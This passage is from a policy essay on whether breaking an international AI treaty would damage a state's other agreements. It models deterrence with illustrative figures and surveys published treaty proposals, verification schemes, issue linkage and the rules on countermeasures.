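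If Arvia sold the world's most capable AI systems, it could enjoy similar protection. Corvane might doubt its word and still buy from it. However, Brooks and Wohlforth describe a country already at the centre of the world economy, and finishing a training run does not put a state there. Arvia would need time to turn its system into products that other states could not do without, and until then they could still refuse to deal with it.

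They also acknowledge that even the American policymakers most inclined to act alone want more allies and nothing close to a full withdrawal from institutions. The advantages of cooperation are clearest in economic affairs. A state that leads in military technology could therefore still care about its reputation as a trading partner, which is the part of its reputation that an AI breach should damage least.

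A state can lift a penalty because it needs the offender's help, even when the offender is weak. The United States had imposed economic sanctions on Pakistan over its 1998 nuclear test. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it wanted Pakistan's help against terrorism. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, it promptly revoked the sanctions, arranged $600 million in development assistance and said it would move to reschedule $3 billion of Pakistani debt. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so the case involves deliberate sanctions rather than trust lost through a broken treaty. A government cannot revoke distrust as it can sanctions, but it can still sign an agreement with a state it distrusts.

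A government that expects lasting dominance also has less need for other states' trust. In Cole and Kehoe's model of sovereign debt, a relationship worth 4 a year forever is worth 80 today at 5% interest. If the government expected to need that relationship for only two more years, it would be worth about 7. Arvia's leaders would make much the same calculation if they thought they could soon dictate terms to everyone. If they were overconfident, they would suffer the full loss of trust even though the prospect of it had not deterred them.

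Even a dominant state needs some trust from others. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, reports that strong states succeed in only a third of their attempts at coercion. He blames this partly on an "assurance dilemma", in which targets refuse to give way because they expect punishment even if they obey. Making a threat more believable makes it harder for the target to believe that it will be left alone afterwards.

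If a dominant Arvia told Belmar to shut down its AI programme and promised to respect its independence in return, the promise would come from a much stronger state that had already lied about AI. Belmar might refuse, or hide its programme. Arvia's deception would then have lost it an easy settlement, but only as long as Belmar could still back up its refusal. With a decisive advantage, Arvia might be able to impose the terms it had failed to negotiate.

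### If the cheating fails

If inspectors found the run half finished, or Belmar caught up within a year, Arvia would have a record of cheating and would still need markets, loans and allies like any ordinary country. Guzman notes that states with more opportunities for future cooperation have more to gain from a good reputation, and a state that failed to win the race would have about as many of those opportunities as before. The penalty is therefore greatest for the states that gain least from cheating. A government that gives itself only an even chance of winning can't ignore that penalty, as it could if it were sure of winning.

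How a state cheated may matter as much as what it hoped to win. A reliable government might cheat once, in a panic about a rival, but it is less likely to spend several years building hidden data centres, signing false declarations and coaching officials to mislead inspectors.

Suppose a quarter of the reliable states that cheat would do so in this prolonged way, compared with three quarters of the opportunists that cheat. The probability that Arvia is reliable and cheated this way is then 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.08, and the probability that it is an opportunist and did so is 0.18 × 0.75 = 0.135. Corvane's belief that Arvia is reliable falls to 0.37, and its expectation of compliance on customs falls to 67%, close to the 63% that followed an ordinary breach. On these figures, prolonged deception brings back most of the reputational damage that the size of the prize had removed.

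Some partners could judge Arvia on direct evidence instead of inferences about its character. To hide its chips from the monitors, Arvia may have forged import papers or registered false companies. If so, the customs service that Corvane was about to rely on would have committed violations in Corvane's own field.

Proof of skilled deception complicates the ranking of agreements by temptation. Downs and Jones point out that information about compliance is very poor for many agreements and often comes from the states' own reports. A fisheries agreement that relies on each country to count its own catch honestly could be damaged more by such proof than a tariff agreement, since any exporter can find out at the border what tariff Arvia charges.

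Even so, Arvia could deceive others for a long time and still keep most of its agreements. The Soviet Union signed START while it was lying about its biological weapons.

### Less distrust, more fear

Arvia's best excuse is that no government could have resisted such an advantage, but that also gives other states a strong reason to fear Arvia. Blandford expects that when a state violates a security agreement, other states' responses to the threat will harm it much more than exclusion from future treaties.

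How much other states react out of lost trust, and how much out of fear, should also depend on what the violator stood to gain. A breach for a small gain is strong evidence of dishonesty but gives few countries cause for alarm, while a breach for a decisive strategic advantage is weaker evidence of dishonesty but threatens almost everyone. Dorsa, the neighbour that stopped selling Arvia machines for making chips, could fully trust Arvia's trade promises and still refuse to sell.

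Much of this response to the threat would follow even a lawful withdrawal. But the violation itself causes extra alarm, and a larger gain does not excuse that.

Blandford relies on research by the political scientist Stephen Walt and others, who found that states facing a threat have usually joined forces against it instead of siding with it. But states have less reason to join forces when they see no hope of resisting, as would be the case if Arvia had a decisive lead. If the cheating were discovered late, some of Arvia's neighbours might make terms with it. Their resistance would matter most after the discovery but before the lead became decisive. In that period, Arvia could lose the race if it lost Dorsa's machines, but Corvane's doubts about its food certificates could not have that effect.

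## How much would spillover add to the penalty for breaking an AI treaty?

Spillover would probably add very little to the penalty, though it could still deter a state that was already close to deciding against a violation. On the illustrative figures below, a state that broke an AI treaty would lose about 1.7% of one year's gross domestic product (GDP) through its other agreements. That loss would rarely deter a state that expected to gain a full year's GDP by cheating. Several of the figures are guesses, so how the estimate changes with them matters more than the estimate itself.

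### When cheating stops paying

Suppose Arvia's leaders are comparing a secret training run with keeping the treaty. Their choice depends on five quantities:

- G is the prize, or what Arvia would gain over compliance by winning the AI race.
- p is the chance that the other parties detect the cheating.
- w is the chance that Arvia wins anyway after they detect it.
- L is the collapse penalty.
- S is the spillover cost.

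If nobody detects the run, which has a probability of 1 − p, Arvia gets the prize. If others do detect it, Arvia still wins with probability w, which adds pw to its overall chance. Its expected gain is therefore G(1 − p + pw). It pays L and S whenever others detect the cheating, so its expected loss is p(L + S). Cheating does not pay if

p(L + S) > G(1 − p + pw).

If the prize is worth 100, the chance of detection is 80% and the chance of winning after detection is 20%, Arvia wins undetected 20% of the time and wins after detection another 16% of the time. Its expected gain is therefore 36. It incurs the penalties only 80% of the time, so they must total more than 36/0.8, or 45, to deter it.

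Dividing both sides by p gives L + S > G × [(1 − p)/p + w]. In the example, the bracket is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, so the total penalty, L + S, must exceed 45% of the prize, G. The required penalty grows in proportion to the prize, but a larger prize doesn't make Arvia's trade or loan agreements more valuable.

### Counting the race only once

It is easy to overstate L by including a loss that w already accounts for. When Belmar catches Arvia and goes back to racing, Arvia's chance of winning falls from certainty to 20%. An analyst who counted that fall again in L, at a value of 80, would get an expected loss of 64 against an expected gain of 36. Cheating would then seem to leave Arvia worse off on average, even if the collapse did Arvia no other harm, when it would actually leave Arvia 36 better off.

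L should include only Arvia's losses from the collapse, other than its reduced chance of the prize. These include the expense of a faster programme, the harm to Arvia if Belmar won, and the added risk of a disaster once several states are racing. The risk from Arvia's own secret run exists whether or not anyone detects it, so it should be subtracted when calculating G.

These losses could be large. If Arvia's leaders would give up ten years' GDP to avoid a catastrophe, each extra percentage point of risk from a general race adds 10% of a year's GDP to L.

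If Dorsa stops selling Arvia chip-making machines, Arvia's programme slows down and w falls. That is a threat response, so also adding it to S would count it twice.

### What Arvia's other agreements are worth

Suppose Arvia's other agreements are worth 3% of its GDP a year, and it loses 8% of that value for seven years. The 8% is Schmidt's estimate of how far ratifications fall after a treaty exit, used here as a stand-in. Arvia would lose 0.24% of GDP a year, or about 1.7% of one year's GDP in total. If the prize equals one year's GDP, S is 1.7 on the scale where the prize is 100. Spillover lowers the level L must exceed to deter Arvia from 45 to about 43.3, so it changes the decision only if L lies between those two numbers.

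All of these inputs are illustrative, but published estimates give some check on the 3%. The US International Trade Commission (USITC, 2021), an independent federal agency, estimated that American trade agreements since 1984 had raised US GDP by $88.8 billion in 2017, or 0.5%. The Kiel Institute's *WTO at 25* puts the gain from World Trade Organization (WTO) membership at about $87 billion a year for the United States and $86 billion for China. The USITC figure also covers multilateral agreements, so adding the two American figures would probably double-count some of the gain. The average WTO member gains a much larger share of GDP, 4.51%.

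For trade alone, 3% seems to overstate spillover in the two countries most able to race. Using 0.5% instead would reduce S to about 0.3% of a year's GDP, while using the WTO average would raise it to 2.5%. The 3% figure leaves some room for loans, investment, shared technology and defence, whose value is harder to measure. A defence pact, for example, may add nothing to GDP in a peaceful year but be worth a great deal in a war.

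The 8% figure is a weaker input because Schmidt counted ratifications without measuring their value. As Schmidt notes, some treaties only write down what states already do, so losing one would do a state almost no harm.

The 8% fall applies to treaties that states have yet to ratify, but the estimate above takes 8% off the value of everything Arvia has already signed. Suppose Arvia built up its 3% evenly over 60 years, so that each year's new agreements add 0.05% of GDP to its annual income. Losing 8% of the new agreements for seven years would cost it about 0.1% of one year's GDP over that period. Even if Arvia never replaced the lost agreements, the total would stay below 0.7% at an interest rate of 5%.

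The estimate also leaves out stricter terms, lost informal help and any extra distrust that deception would cause, all of which would raise the penalty. It ignores one effect that would lower it, which is that a breach reveals less about a state's reliability when the prize is very large. Nobody knows how these errors balance, so it is worth trying much larger and smaller values of S.

### What happens when the inputs change

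Every amount in the table is a percentage of one year's GDP. The chance of detection stays at 80%, and the chance of winning after detection stays at 20%.

| Case | S | Total penalty needed | Spillover changes the decision if L is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1.7 | 45 | 43.3 and 45 |
| Other agreements worth 0.5% of GDP | 0.3 | 45 | 44.7 and 45 |
| Other agreements worth 12% of GDP | 6.7 | 45 | 38.3 and 45 |
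| S five times larger | 8.4 | 45 | 36.6 and 45 |
| Agreements worth 12% of GDP, and a loss five times larger | 33.6 | 45 | 11.4 and 45 |
| Prize ten times larger | 1.7 | 450 | 448.3 and 450 |
| Prize ten times smaller | 1.7 | 4.5 | 2.8 and 4.5 |
| Prize of 3% of GDP | 1.7 | 1.35 | 0 and 1.35 |

If an observer thought every value of L from 0 to 100 was equally likely, then with the starting figures, spillover would have a 1.7% chance of changing Arvia's decision. Multiplying S by five raises that chance to 8.4%, which is no longer trivial but is still too low for a treaty to depend on.

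Spillover alone deters cheating only if the gain from cheating is worth less than about 3.7% of a year's GDP. The gain might be that small when a company hopes for a slightly better product, or when a state runs a little over a computing limit to save money. Spillover could therefore help discourage careless reporting or small overruns, which are common problems in most treaties, but it does little to deter the violation that worries people most.

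The row for agreements worth 12% of GDP represents a state that depends heavily on trade. The figure roughly combines the average gain from WTO membership with the gain from a regional agreement as deep as the European Union's. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom, Bunn et al., 2025) estimated that leaving the European Union had reduced British GDP by 6% to 8% by 2025. Britain left lawfully and lost the agreement itself, so the estimate may not reflect any damage to its reputation, but it gives an idea of how much a trading country can lose when it loses a deep agreement.

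The loss also built up gradually. If it grew evenly from the 2016 referendum to 7% of GDP in 2025, the first seven years would add up to about 20% of one year's GDP. For Arvia, that would be about 12 times the starting estimate of S. A government that feared losing such an agreement entirely would have good reason to hesitate before breaking the AI treaty. But partners seldom give up an agreement they profit from just because they trust the other side a little less. If they expelled Arvia to make it stop violating the treaty, the loss would be a linkage penalty.

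Countries with a lot to lose from distrust are often poorly placed to compete in an AI race. Felbermayr, Larch and colleagues, in *On the heterogeneous trade and welfare effects of GATT/WTO membership*, found that the gains from membership vary widely and that poorer members benefit more. Spillover might deter a small exporting country from hosting a hidden data centre for someone else, but the United States has much less to lose relative to the size of its economy.

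Better monitoring would have a larger effect than spillover. With the starting figures, S has the same effect as raising the chance of detection from 80% to about 81%, or reducing the chance of winning after detection from 20% to about 18%. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would cut the total penalty needed from 45 to about 31.

False accusations weaken the deterrent. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance of wrongly finding a compliant Arvia in breach, after which the treaty ends and other states distrust it. Arvia then risks some of the same penalties whether or not it cheats, so the total penalty needed to deter cheating rises from 45 to 48, an increase larger than S. A cautious government would also have less reason to join, since it could lose the treaty and other states' trust without having done anything wrong.

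### If the cheat succeeds

So far, the estimate has included S whenever Arvia is caught, even if it goes on to win. Patell and Guest (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use a large AI lead to threaten other countries' survival. They conclude that the reputational cost abroad of breaking such a promise could become negligible for a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

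If Arvia incurs S only when it is caught and then fails to win, the average spillover penalty after detection falls from 1.7 to 1.3, so L would have to exceed 43.7 instead of 43.3. The change is small because Arvia usually fails after detection in the example. But if leaders put their chance of winning after detection at 90%, the expected spillover penalty falls to less than 0.2, while the total penalty needed rises to 115.

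Growth could also shrink the cost relative to the economy. Patell and Guest point out that sums that look very large today may seem trivial if powerful AI makes an economy much richer. A loss of 1.7% of today's GDP would be less than 0.2% of an economy ten times the size.

They expect some of the cost to remain, because a state that had to rule by force would give up the advantages of leading willing partners. They also stress that a decisive advantage may not be technically possible. If winning brought only a large commercial lead, Arvia would still need customers and allies. Other states would also learn of the secret run once Arvia began using the system, even if inspectors had missed it. Arvia would then incur S in every case, and L would need to exceed only 42.9.

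*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the opposite extreme, in which no penalty that comes after a state wins the AI race can deter anyone, whether it comes from distrust, tariffs or an alliance. The paper compares the race with a nuclear standoff, in which surviving weapons let the victim of a first strike retaliate. The more destructive that retaliation would be, the larger the prize needed to justify striking first. The loser of the AI race has no comparable way to retaliate, because the model assumes that the winner dominates it in every field.

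### How published models punish a detected cheat

Recent game-theoretic models of AI treaties mostly leave out other agreements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries considering a pause in the development of advanced AI. Each can refuse to join, join and comply, or join and secretly advance. In the main example, before the cost of monitoring, each country receives a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, and one that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. If either refuses to join, both race and each gets 1.0.

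If the rival catches a cheat in time, the cheat also falls back to 1.0, because the rival restarts its own programme. This drop is the only penalty, and it includes both the race's risk and the reduced chance of winning, so the race counts only once.

In Gan's illustrative payoffs, a country that cheats successfully gains 0.7 over compliance, and one that is discovered in time loses 1.5. Because the possible loss is more than twice the possible gain, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. The threshold is this low because Gan assumes that both countries badly want to avoid a race, and Gan says that some of the payoff values have no evidence behind them. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

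If S is again 1.7% of the gain from cheating, adding this spillover cost to the example lowers the required chance of detection only slightly, from 31.8% to 31.6%.

In the model, the agreement is also worth keeping for only a limited time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up in 12 months at the start but in less than six months after two years. Monitoring would therefore have to detect violations sooner, which costs more, and after 18.9 months it would cost more than the agreement is worth to its members. Spillover of this size would extend that limit by less than a week, and spillover five times as large would extend it by about a month. By comparison, Gan calculates that halving the cost of monitoring would extend it by almost 13 months.

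*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies tamper-resistant devices that could check or restrict how states use AI chips. It includes a simpler model in which the treaty collapses as soon as anyone detects cheating. Keeping the existing balance of power is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. With a 10% risk of catastrophe in a race, cheating is worthwhile only if the first state to cheat has at least a 74% chance of winning.

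The 74% threshold already accounts for the rival's return to racing, so adding a separate collapse penalty for the lost chance of winning would repeat the mistake described earlier. A spillover loss equal to 1% of the value of the existing balance would raise the threshold only from 74.1% to 74.8%. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold would fall to about 56%. Uncertainty about how much leaders want to win affects the threshold far more than uncertainty about spillover.

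The same work discusses trust, but within the AI treaty. If inspectors found one secret data centre, the other parties would wonder how many more there were, and the violator might have to accept more intrusive inspections. This loss of trust could be serious for a state that wanted to restore the treaty, but it falls outside S, which covers only other agreements.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost all economically relevant work. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They find that pausing can serve both states' interests if leaders think losing control of the technology would be bad enough. The two states are most tempted to race when they are almost level.

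That calculation includes no sanctions or reputational losses. Spillover would be most likely to help when the leading state wants to pause but the trailing state sees a chance to overtake it. Even a small added penalty could deter the trailing state if its decision was close. Spillover would help much less between evenly matched rivals who both expect victory to be decisive.

Gan and Roussel and colleagues are testing whether the dangers of a race can support an agreement, and leaving out outside penalties, such as lost reputation, makes that test harder to pass. The omission does not mean that they think reputation is worth nothing. Still, their results show that agreements can hold without spillover if leaders fear a race enough, and why spillover makes little difference if leaders don't.

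### What proposals rely on instead

Most work on enforcing AI treaties tries to make cheating difficult or to stop it early. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement should be under control. It divides the task into preventing states from acquiring uncontrolled chips, finding capacity that has gone unnoticed, and keeping controlled capacity from escaping. Success at these tasks would raise p and might lower w in the inequality, but it would not change the penalty for a breach.

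Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) also focuses on detection and deliberately leaves enforcement aside. They assume that the cheaters will be well-resourced states, and an 80% chance of detecting such a state would be optimistic with today's tools. If the chance is 50%, the total penalty needed in the main example rises from 45 to 120, and S is still 1.7.

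MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let members punish a violator directly. They could impose sanctions and restrict its assets, and if other methods failed they could carry out limited cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The sanctions would be linkage penalties, while an attack on a data centre would mainly reduce w by stopping the violator before it won. Similar reasoning underlies the treaty's rule for lawful withdrawal, which would give a departing state 12 months to help the others confirm that it could no longer build dangerous AI.

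Other states might not carry out threats of force or sanctions. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), leaders might be unwilling to commit to military action, which would weaken deterrence, but leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. Spillover avoids this problem because nobody has to organise it, though this would matter more if the losses were larger.

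Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and the members of NATO sign an agreement capping the computing power used to train AI. He assumes a pessimistic case in which no member can shut down another's AI infrastructure and only minor material pressures hold the great powers to the agreement. He concludes that the main reason to comply would be the reputational cost of a violation. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain.

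Finke's reputational cost may be broader than S, since it could include lost prestige or a worse position in later AI talks. But if the material penalties really are minor, spillover probably wouldn't add enough. With L at 5 and a prize of one year's GDP, S would have to exceed 40, or about 24 times the starting estimate. Even losing all other agreements, worth 3% of GDP, for seven years would come to only 21.

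Finke's agreement could still hold if leaders thought the prize was small. He assumes that governments would see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. Leaders who believed that might expect a secret training run to harm their own country, in which case G could be close to zero or negative, and a modest reputational cost would be enough to outweigh any remaining temptation. The treaty would then depend on members continuing to see AI as that dangerous. If one government came to think that it could build the system safely and win, its prize could rise from nothing to several years' GDP while the value of its other agreements stayed the same.

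## Can an AI treaty be written so that cheating costs more elsewhere?

An AI treaty can make cheating more damaging to a state's other agreements, but mostly through deliberate penalties, because its wording can do little to make other states more distrustful. Negotiators can bring in more members, have inspectors publish their findings, and tie the treaty to agreements on trade, finance or technology. The first two could spread distrust somewhat further. A written tie replaces an uncertain loss of trust with a penalty that everyone knows in advance. That penalty could be several times larger than the likely harm from lost trust across other agreements, provided that the law lets other states impose it and they are willing to accept the losses they would incur by doing so.

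### More members, with more at stake

If mostly a treaty's own members react to a broken commitment, almost no states would react to a violation of a treaty between only Arvia and Belmar. On Schmidt's figures, a state that leaves a treaty loses about 29 ratifications over seven years if 25 members remain, and would lose about 116 if 100 remained.

That projection assumes that the extra members would care as much as the original ones. Corvane has no AI industry, so it would give up almost nothing by joining and might not feel wronged when Arvia cheated. It would care more if membership brought benefits that a violation could end. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. The team also notes that a member could secretly move forbidden research to a country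 outside the treaty. Wide membership leaves fewer such countries and so makes detection more likely, which deters cheating more than spillover does.

However, a large membership slows decisions and gives more governments access to sensitive information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, tries to avoid these problems by seeking worldwide membership but leaving the main decisions to an Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China. Other members could request inspections and recommend amendments, but the council could reject either. A country with so little say might treat a violation as a dispute between two great powers and keep dealing with the violator as before.

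### Findings that other governments can use

An impartial finding makes a violation harder to deny and helps governments that want to punish the violator. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, argues that institutions can clarify ambiguous rules and establish whether a state broke them. Working through an institution also provides evidence about the punisher's motives, because a government that accepts the delay and scrutiny is less likely to be using the breach as a pretext. The argument is theoretical, but the sanctions on Iran fit it, since the inspectors' findings gave even Russia and China a basis for joining in.

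Publishing evidence can reveal how someone obtained it. If Belmar has an informant inside Arvia's project, a detailed public report could identify that person. One solution is to use intelligence only to decide where to send inspectors, and then publish what the inspectors find. The draft agreement cites a precedent from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which called for a special inspection of North Korea's undeclared plutonium production after receiving intelligence from other states. Under the draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could watch the site and search departing vehicles in the meantime. Arvia could hardly remove thousands of chips in a day, but it could send a copy of the trained model elsewhere.

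The draft's greater weakness is its rule for reaching a finding. The Executive Council needs consensus for its active decisions, including special inspections of suspected sites and probably rulings that a member has broken the treaty. If Arvia sat on the council, it could block both an inspection of its own data centre and a finding against it. The United States and China would each receive all the technical staff's information and could investigate independently. That might be enough for Belmar to restart its own programme, but Corvane would still have to decide whether to believe Belmar or Arvia. The dispute procedure does not require the council to publish its conclusions.

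Negotiators could have the treaty's technical staff publish whether a breach had occurred, without giving the accused a vote, and leave governments to decide how to respond. Automatic publication would also stop a victim from hiding a violation, as the United States and Britain did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. But quiet diplomacy is sometimes the best way to stop a project, because a government may find it harder to back down after a public accusation. Some governments might also refuse to join a treaty whose inspectors they could not block.

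### Tying the treaty to trade or finance

Issue linkage makes benefits under one agreement depend on conduct under another. In *Linkage Politics*, Lohmann (1997) studies it using the repeated prisoners' dilemma, a game in which two players gain from lasting cooperation but each is tempted to cheat in any single round. With issue linkage, cheating on one subject ends cooperation on another. Lohmann also considers player linkage, in which third parties join in the punishment.

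An example with invented numbers shows how linking the AI treaty to another agreement can discourage cheating. Suppose Arvia would gain 50 by cheating on the AI treaty and lose 30 when the treaty ended. By cheating on its trade agreement with Belmar, it would gain 10 and lose 40. If the agreements are separate, Arvia breaks the AI treaty and keeps the trade agreement.

Now suppose both governments agree that breaking either agreement ends both. If Arvia cheats on one, it should cheat on both, because it will lose both anyway. It would gain 60 and lose 70, so it complies with both. The trade agreement had 30 more deterrence than it needed, and 20 of that now covers the AI treaty's shortfall. Lohmann describes the same kind of transfer between domestic and international politics, with a "credibility surplus" at one level offsetting a deficit at the other.

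Belmar ends the trade agreement because both sides agreed that it would, so this kind of deterrence does not depend on anyone believing that a state that hides a training run will also cheat on tariffs. That is a major advantage because there is little evidence that distrust spreads from one field to another.

But suppose the gain from cheating on the AI treaty rises from 50 to 100. Arvia would then gain 110 by breaking both agreements and lose only 70, so it cheats, and the trade agreement collapses along with the AI treaty. Without the link, the trade agreement would have survived. Lohmann likewise finds conditions in which governments do better by keeping domestic and international issues apart. A link therefore deters cheating when the temptation is moderate but makes matters worse when it is very large, as perhaps with the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage. A mistaken accusation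 would also end both agreements.

Even a substantial link might not be enough. If Arvia's other agreements are worth 3% of its GDP a year, as in the earlier estimate, suspending a third of them by value for seven years would cost it 7% of one year's GDP, about four times the estimated spillover cost. Deterring Arvia takes a total expected loss of 45% of one year's GDP, so the collapse penalty would still have to supply 38%, before counting spillover. If Arvia thought there was only a 50% chance that its partners would carry out the threat, the expected loss from the link would fall to 3.5%.

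The size of the penalty also depends on which benefits negotiators choose. The tariff cuts in the September 2026 understandings between the United States and China cover 30 billion dollars of goods, only about 0.1% of American GDP. Access to finance or advanced chips could matter far more.

There is little direct evidence that such links make states keep their promises. Some governments evidently expect them to help, since the stricter alliance treaties in Mattes's study sometimes tied the alliance to other issues. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, argues that linking issues helps governments overcome domestic resistance to freer farm trade, and that institutions make the links more credible. A trade link might similarly give Arvia's exporters a reason to defend the AI treaty. They could oppose an open withdrawal, or press the government to shut down a secret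 project once inspectors had found it.

### Who would impose the penalty?

Punishing a violator also hurts the state that does it. All members of a treaty may gain if somebody punishes a cheater, but each would prefer that another member did it. Thompson calls this the sanctioners' dilemma. The harm can be political as well as material, because other governments may suspect that the punisher is pursuing its own interests, and may oppose it or cooperate with it less.

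Thompson models a possible violator, a powerful state that could punish it, and a third state that represents everyone else. In this example, which again uses invented numbers, they are Arvia, Belmar and Corvane. Belmar would lose 30 from Arvia's violation, and sanctions would lose it 20 in trade. If Corvane opposed the sanctions, Belmar would lose another 15.

- If Corvane supports the sanctions, Belmar pays 20 to avoid a loss of 30, so it imposes them.
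- If Corvane opposes them, Belmar would have to pay 35, so it ignores the violation.

Corvane weighs its own losses. It would lose 8 through criticism if it supported sanctions that others might consider unlawful, and 5 in goodwill from Belmar if it opposed them, so it opposes them. If inspectors publish a clear finding and the loss from supporting sanctions falls to 2, Corvane supports them and Belmar goes ahead. Belmar could also win Corvane's support with a favour worth slightly more than 3, which is much less than the 15 Belmar would otherwise lose.

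A finding makes punishment more likely this way, but not more severe. The sanctions deter Arvia only if it would lose more from them than from complying, and complying may mean giving up an enormous gain.

Thompson is fairly optimistic about enforcement, because a powerful state may gain so much from a set of rules that it will defend them alone, and it can earn a reputation both for toughness and for upholding the law by doing so. But one of the main reasons to punish is to deter other states from breaking the same rules, and that reason disappears if Belmar has already declared the treaty dead. The model also assumes that sanctions remove the harm from the violation. If Arvia has already trained and copied its system, Belmar could lose 20 by imposing sanctions and still lose 30 from the violation. Sanctions are therefore more credible if detection comes early and the treaty survives.

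Automatic penalties can help when states are waiting for each other to act. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China refused to recognise them, which shows that each government still decides whether to apply a penalty that cannot be vetoed.

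### What the law allows after a breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets one party to a two-party treaty suspend or end it if the other commits a material breach, meaning it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. In a larger treaty, the other members can end it only by unanimous agreement. But any one of them may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position, as a secret race for powerful AI probably would.

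The member must notify the others and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. A government that discovers a breach and carries on as though the treaty were still in force can lose the right to invoke the breach, so a victim that keeps a violation quiet takes a risk.

Article 60 applies only to the broken treaty. When Belmar suspended Arvia's tariff cuts, it broke its own promise under a trade agreement that Arvia had kept. To justify this, Belmar would have to rely on the law of countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state may use to make a violator comply. The International Law Commission's *Countermeasures* (2001), part of a widely used statement of the law by a UN body of legal experts, does not require the response to be in the same field as the breach. It does set several conditions:

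- Arvia must really have broken the treaty and injured Belmar. If Belmar's intelligence was wrong, Belmar may itself have acted unlawfully.
- Belmar must first call on Arvia to comply and offer to negotiate. The articles, as reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), let it take urgent steps to preserve its rights before making that offer.
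- The measures must be proportionate to the injury, which is easier to show if they concern a related subject.
- They must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Belmar has to end them once Arvia has stopped the violation and made amends.
- They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

A penalty must aim to restore compliance, not to punish, so it would be unlawful to keep one in place after Arvia had put the violation right. But Arvia could keep a hidden copy of its model, so the two sides might argue for years about whether it had complied.

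A trade agreement can also exclude countermeasures or require permission for them, as the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) do. Mexico ran into this problem when it defended a tax on soft drinks at the WTO as a way to make the United States comply with the North American Free Trade Agreement. A WTO panel rejected that defence in 2005, and the WTO's appeal body agreed. According to the Commission's text and the rulings published with it, two tribunals hearing claims by food companies also refused to accept the tax as a valid countermeasure.

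Corvane's position is even less certain, because the breach may not have injured it. States that were not injured have sometimes acted anyway. After Poland imposed martial law in 1981, the United States suspended Soviet and Polish airlines' landing rights, and several other Western countries suspended Poland's, without following the procedures in their air treaties. In 1998 Britain stopped Yugoslav flights over the crisis in Kosovo instead of giving the required year's notice. The Commission concluded that there were too few such cases to establish a clear right to act this way. The cases suggest that legal doubts may not stop a determined government from imposing a linked penalty, though the doubts give the target an argument against it.

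Much of the harm from lost trust comes from choices that need no legal justification. Corvane, for example, has no duty to sign a new customs agreement with Arvia or to offer it good terms. Arvia's existing agreements give it some protection until its partners can lawfully leave them.

A written link avoids most of these difficulties, because the *Vienna Convention* lets states suspend or end a treaty in the ways the treaty itself provides. The link is safest in the trade agreement, which could let members suspend its benefits after a finding of an AI violation. A clause in the AI treaty alone would not bind trade partners that had never joined it. Arvia and Belmar could fairly easily amend an agreement between the two of them, but changing rules shared by the whole WTO would be much harder.

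### What AI treaty proposals provide

The draft agreement on superintelligence gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring, require the member to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions (last-resort measures such as cyber or military attacks). But the draft sets no amounts for the sanctions, names no agreements to suspend and requires nobody to act. The sanctioners' dilemma therefore remains, and it is unclear whether a call for sanctions would override members' trade commitments to each other.

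The draft does more to make force politically easier to use. Members promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action, but they make no similar promise about trade sanctions. A single member could also act on credible evidence without a prior vote, so Arvia could not use its council seat to protect its data centre. The member would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and the council would review the action. Since countermeasures may not involve force, the draft relies on the right of self-defence, including a right to act pre-emptively that many lawyers dispute.

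The draft's commentary also suggests giving the United States and China switches that could permanently shut off each other's large computing clusters, or moving important hardware to third countries that could confiscate it. Such penalties would do the punisher little harm, which largely avoids the sanctioners' dilemma. However, a state about to race could use its switch first to disable its rival, and any chips it had hidden would have no switch. These penalties would also affect only AI, not the violator's other agreements.

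The MIRI Technical Governance Team also considers a coalition that some countries refuse to join. The coalition would deny outsiders advanced chips and ban imports of their AI services, and it could add broader trade restrictions and sanctions. A member caught cheating would lose a lot if the coalition expelled it and treated it the same way. The import ban might be easier to sustain than most sanctions because some firms inside the coalition would want it. The team expects companies outside to undercut those that have to follow the coalition's safety rules.

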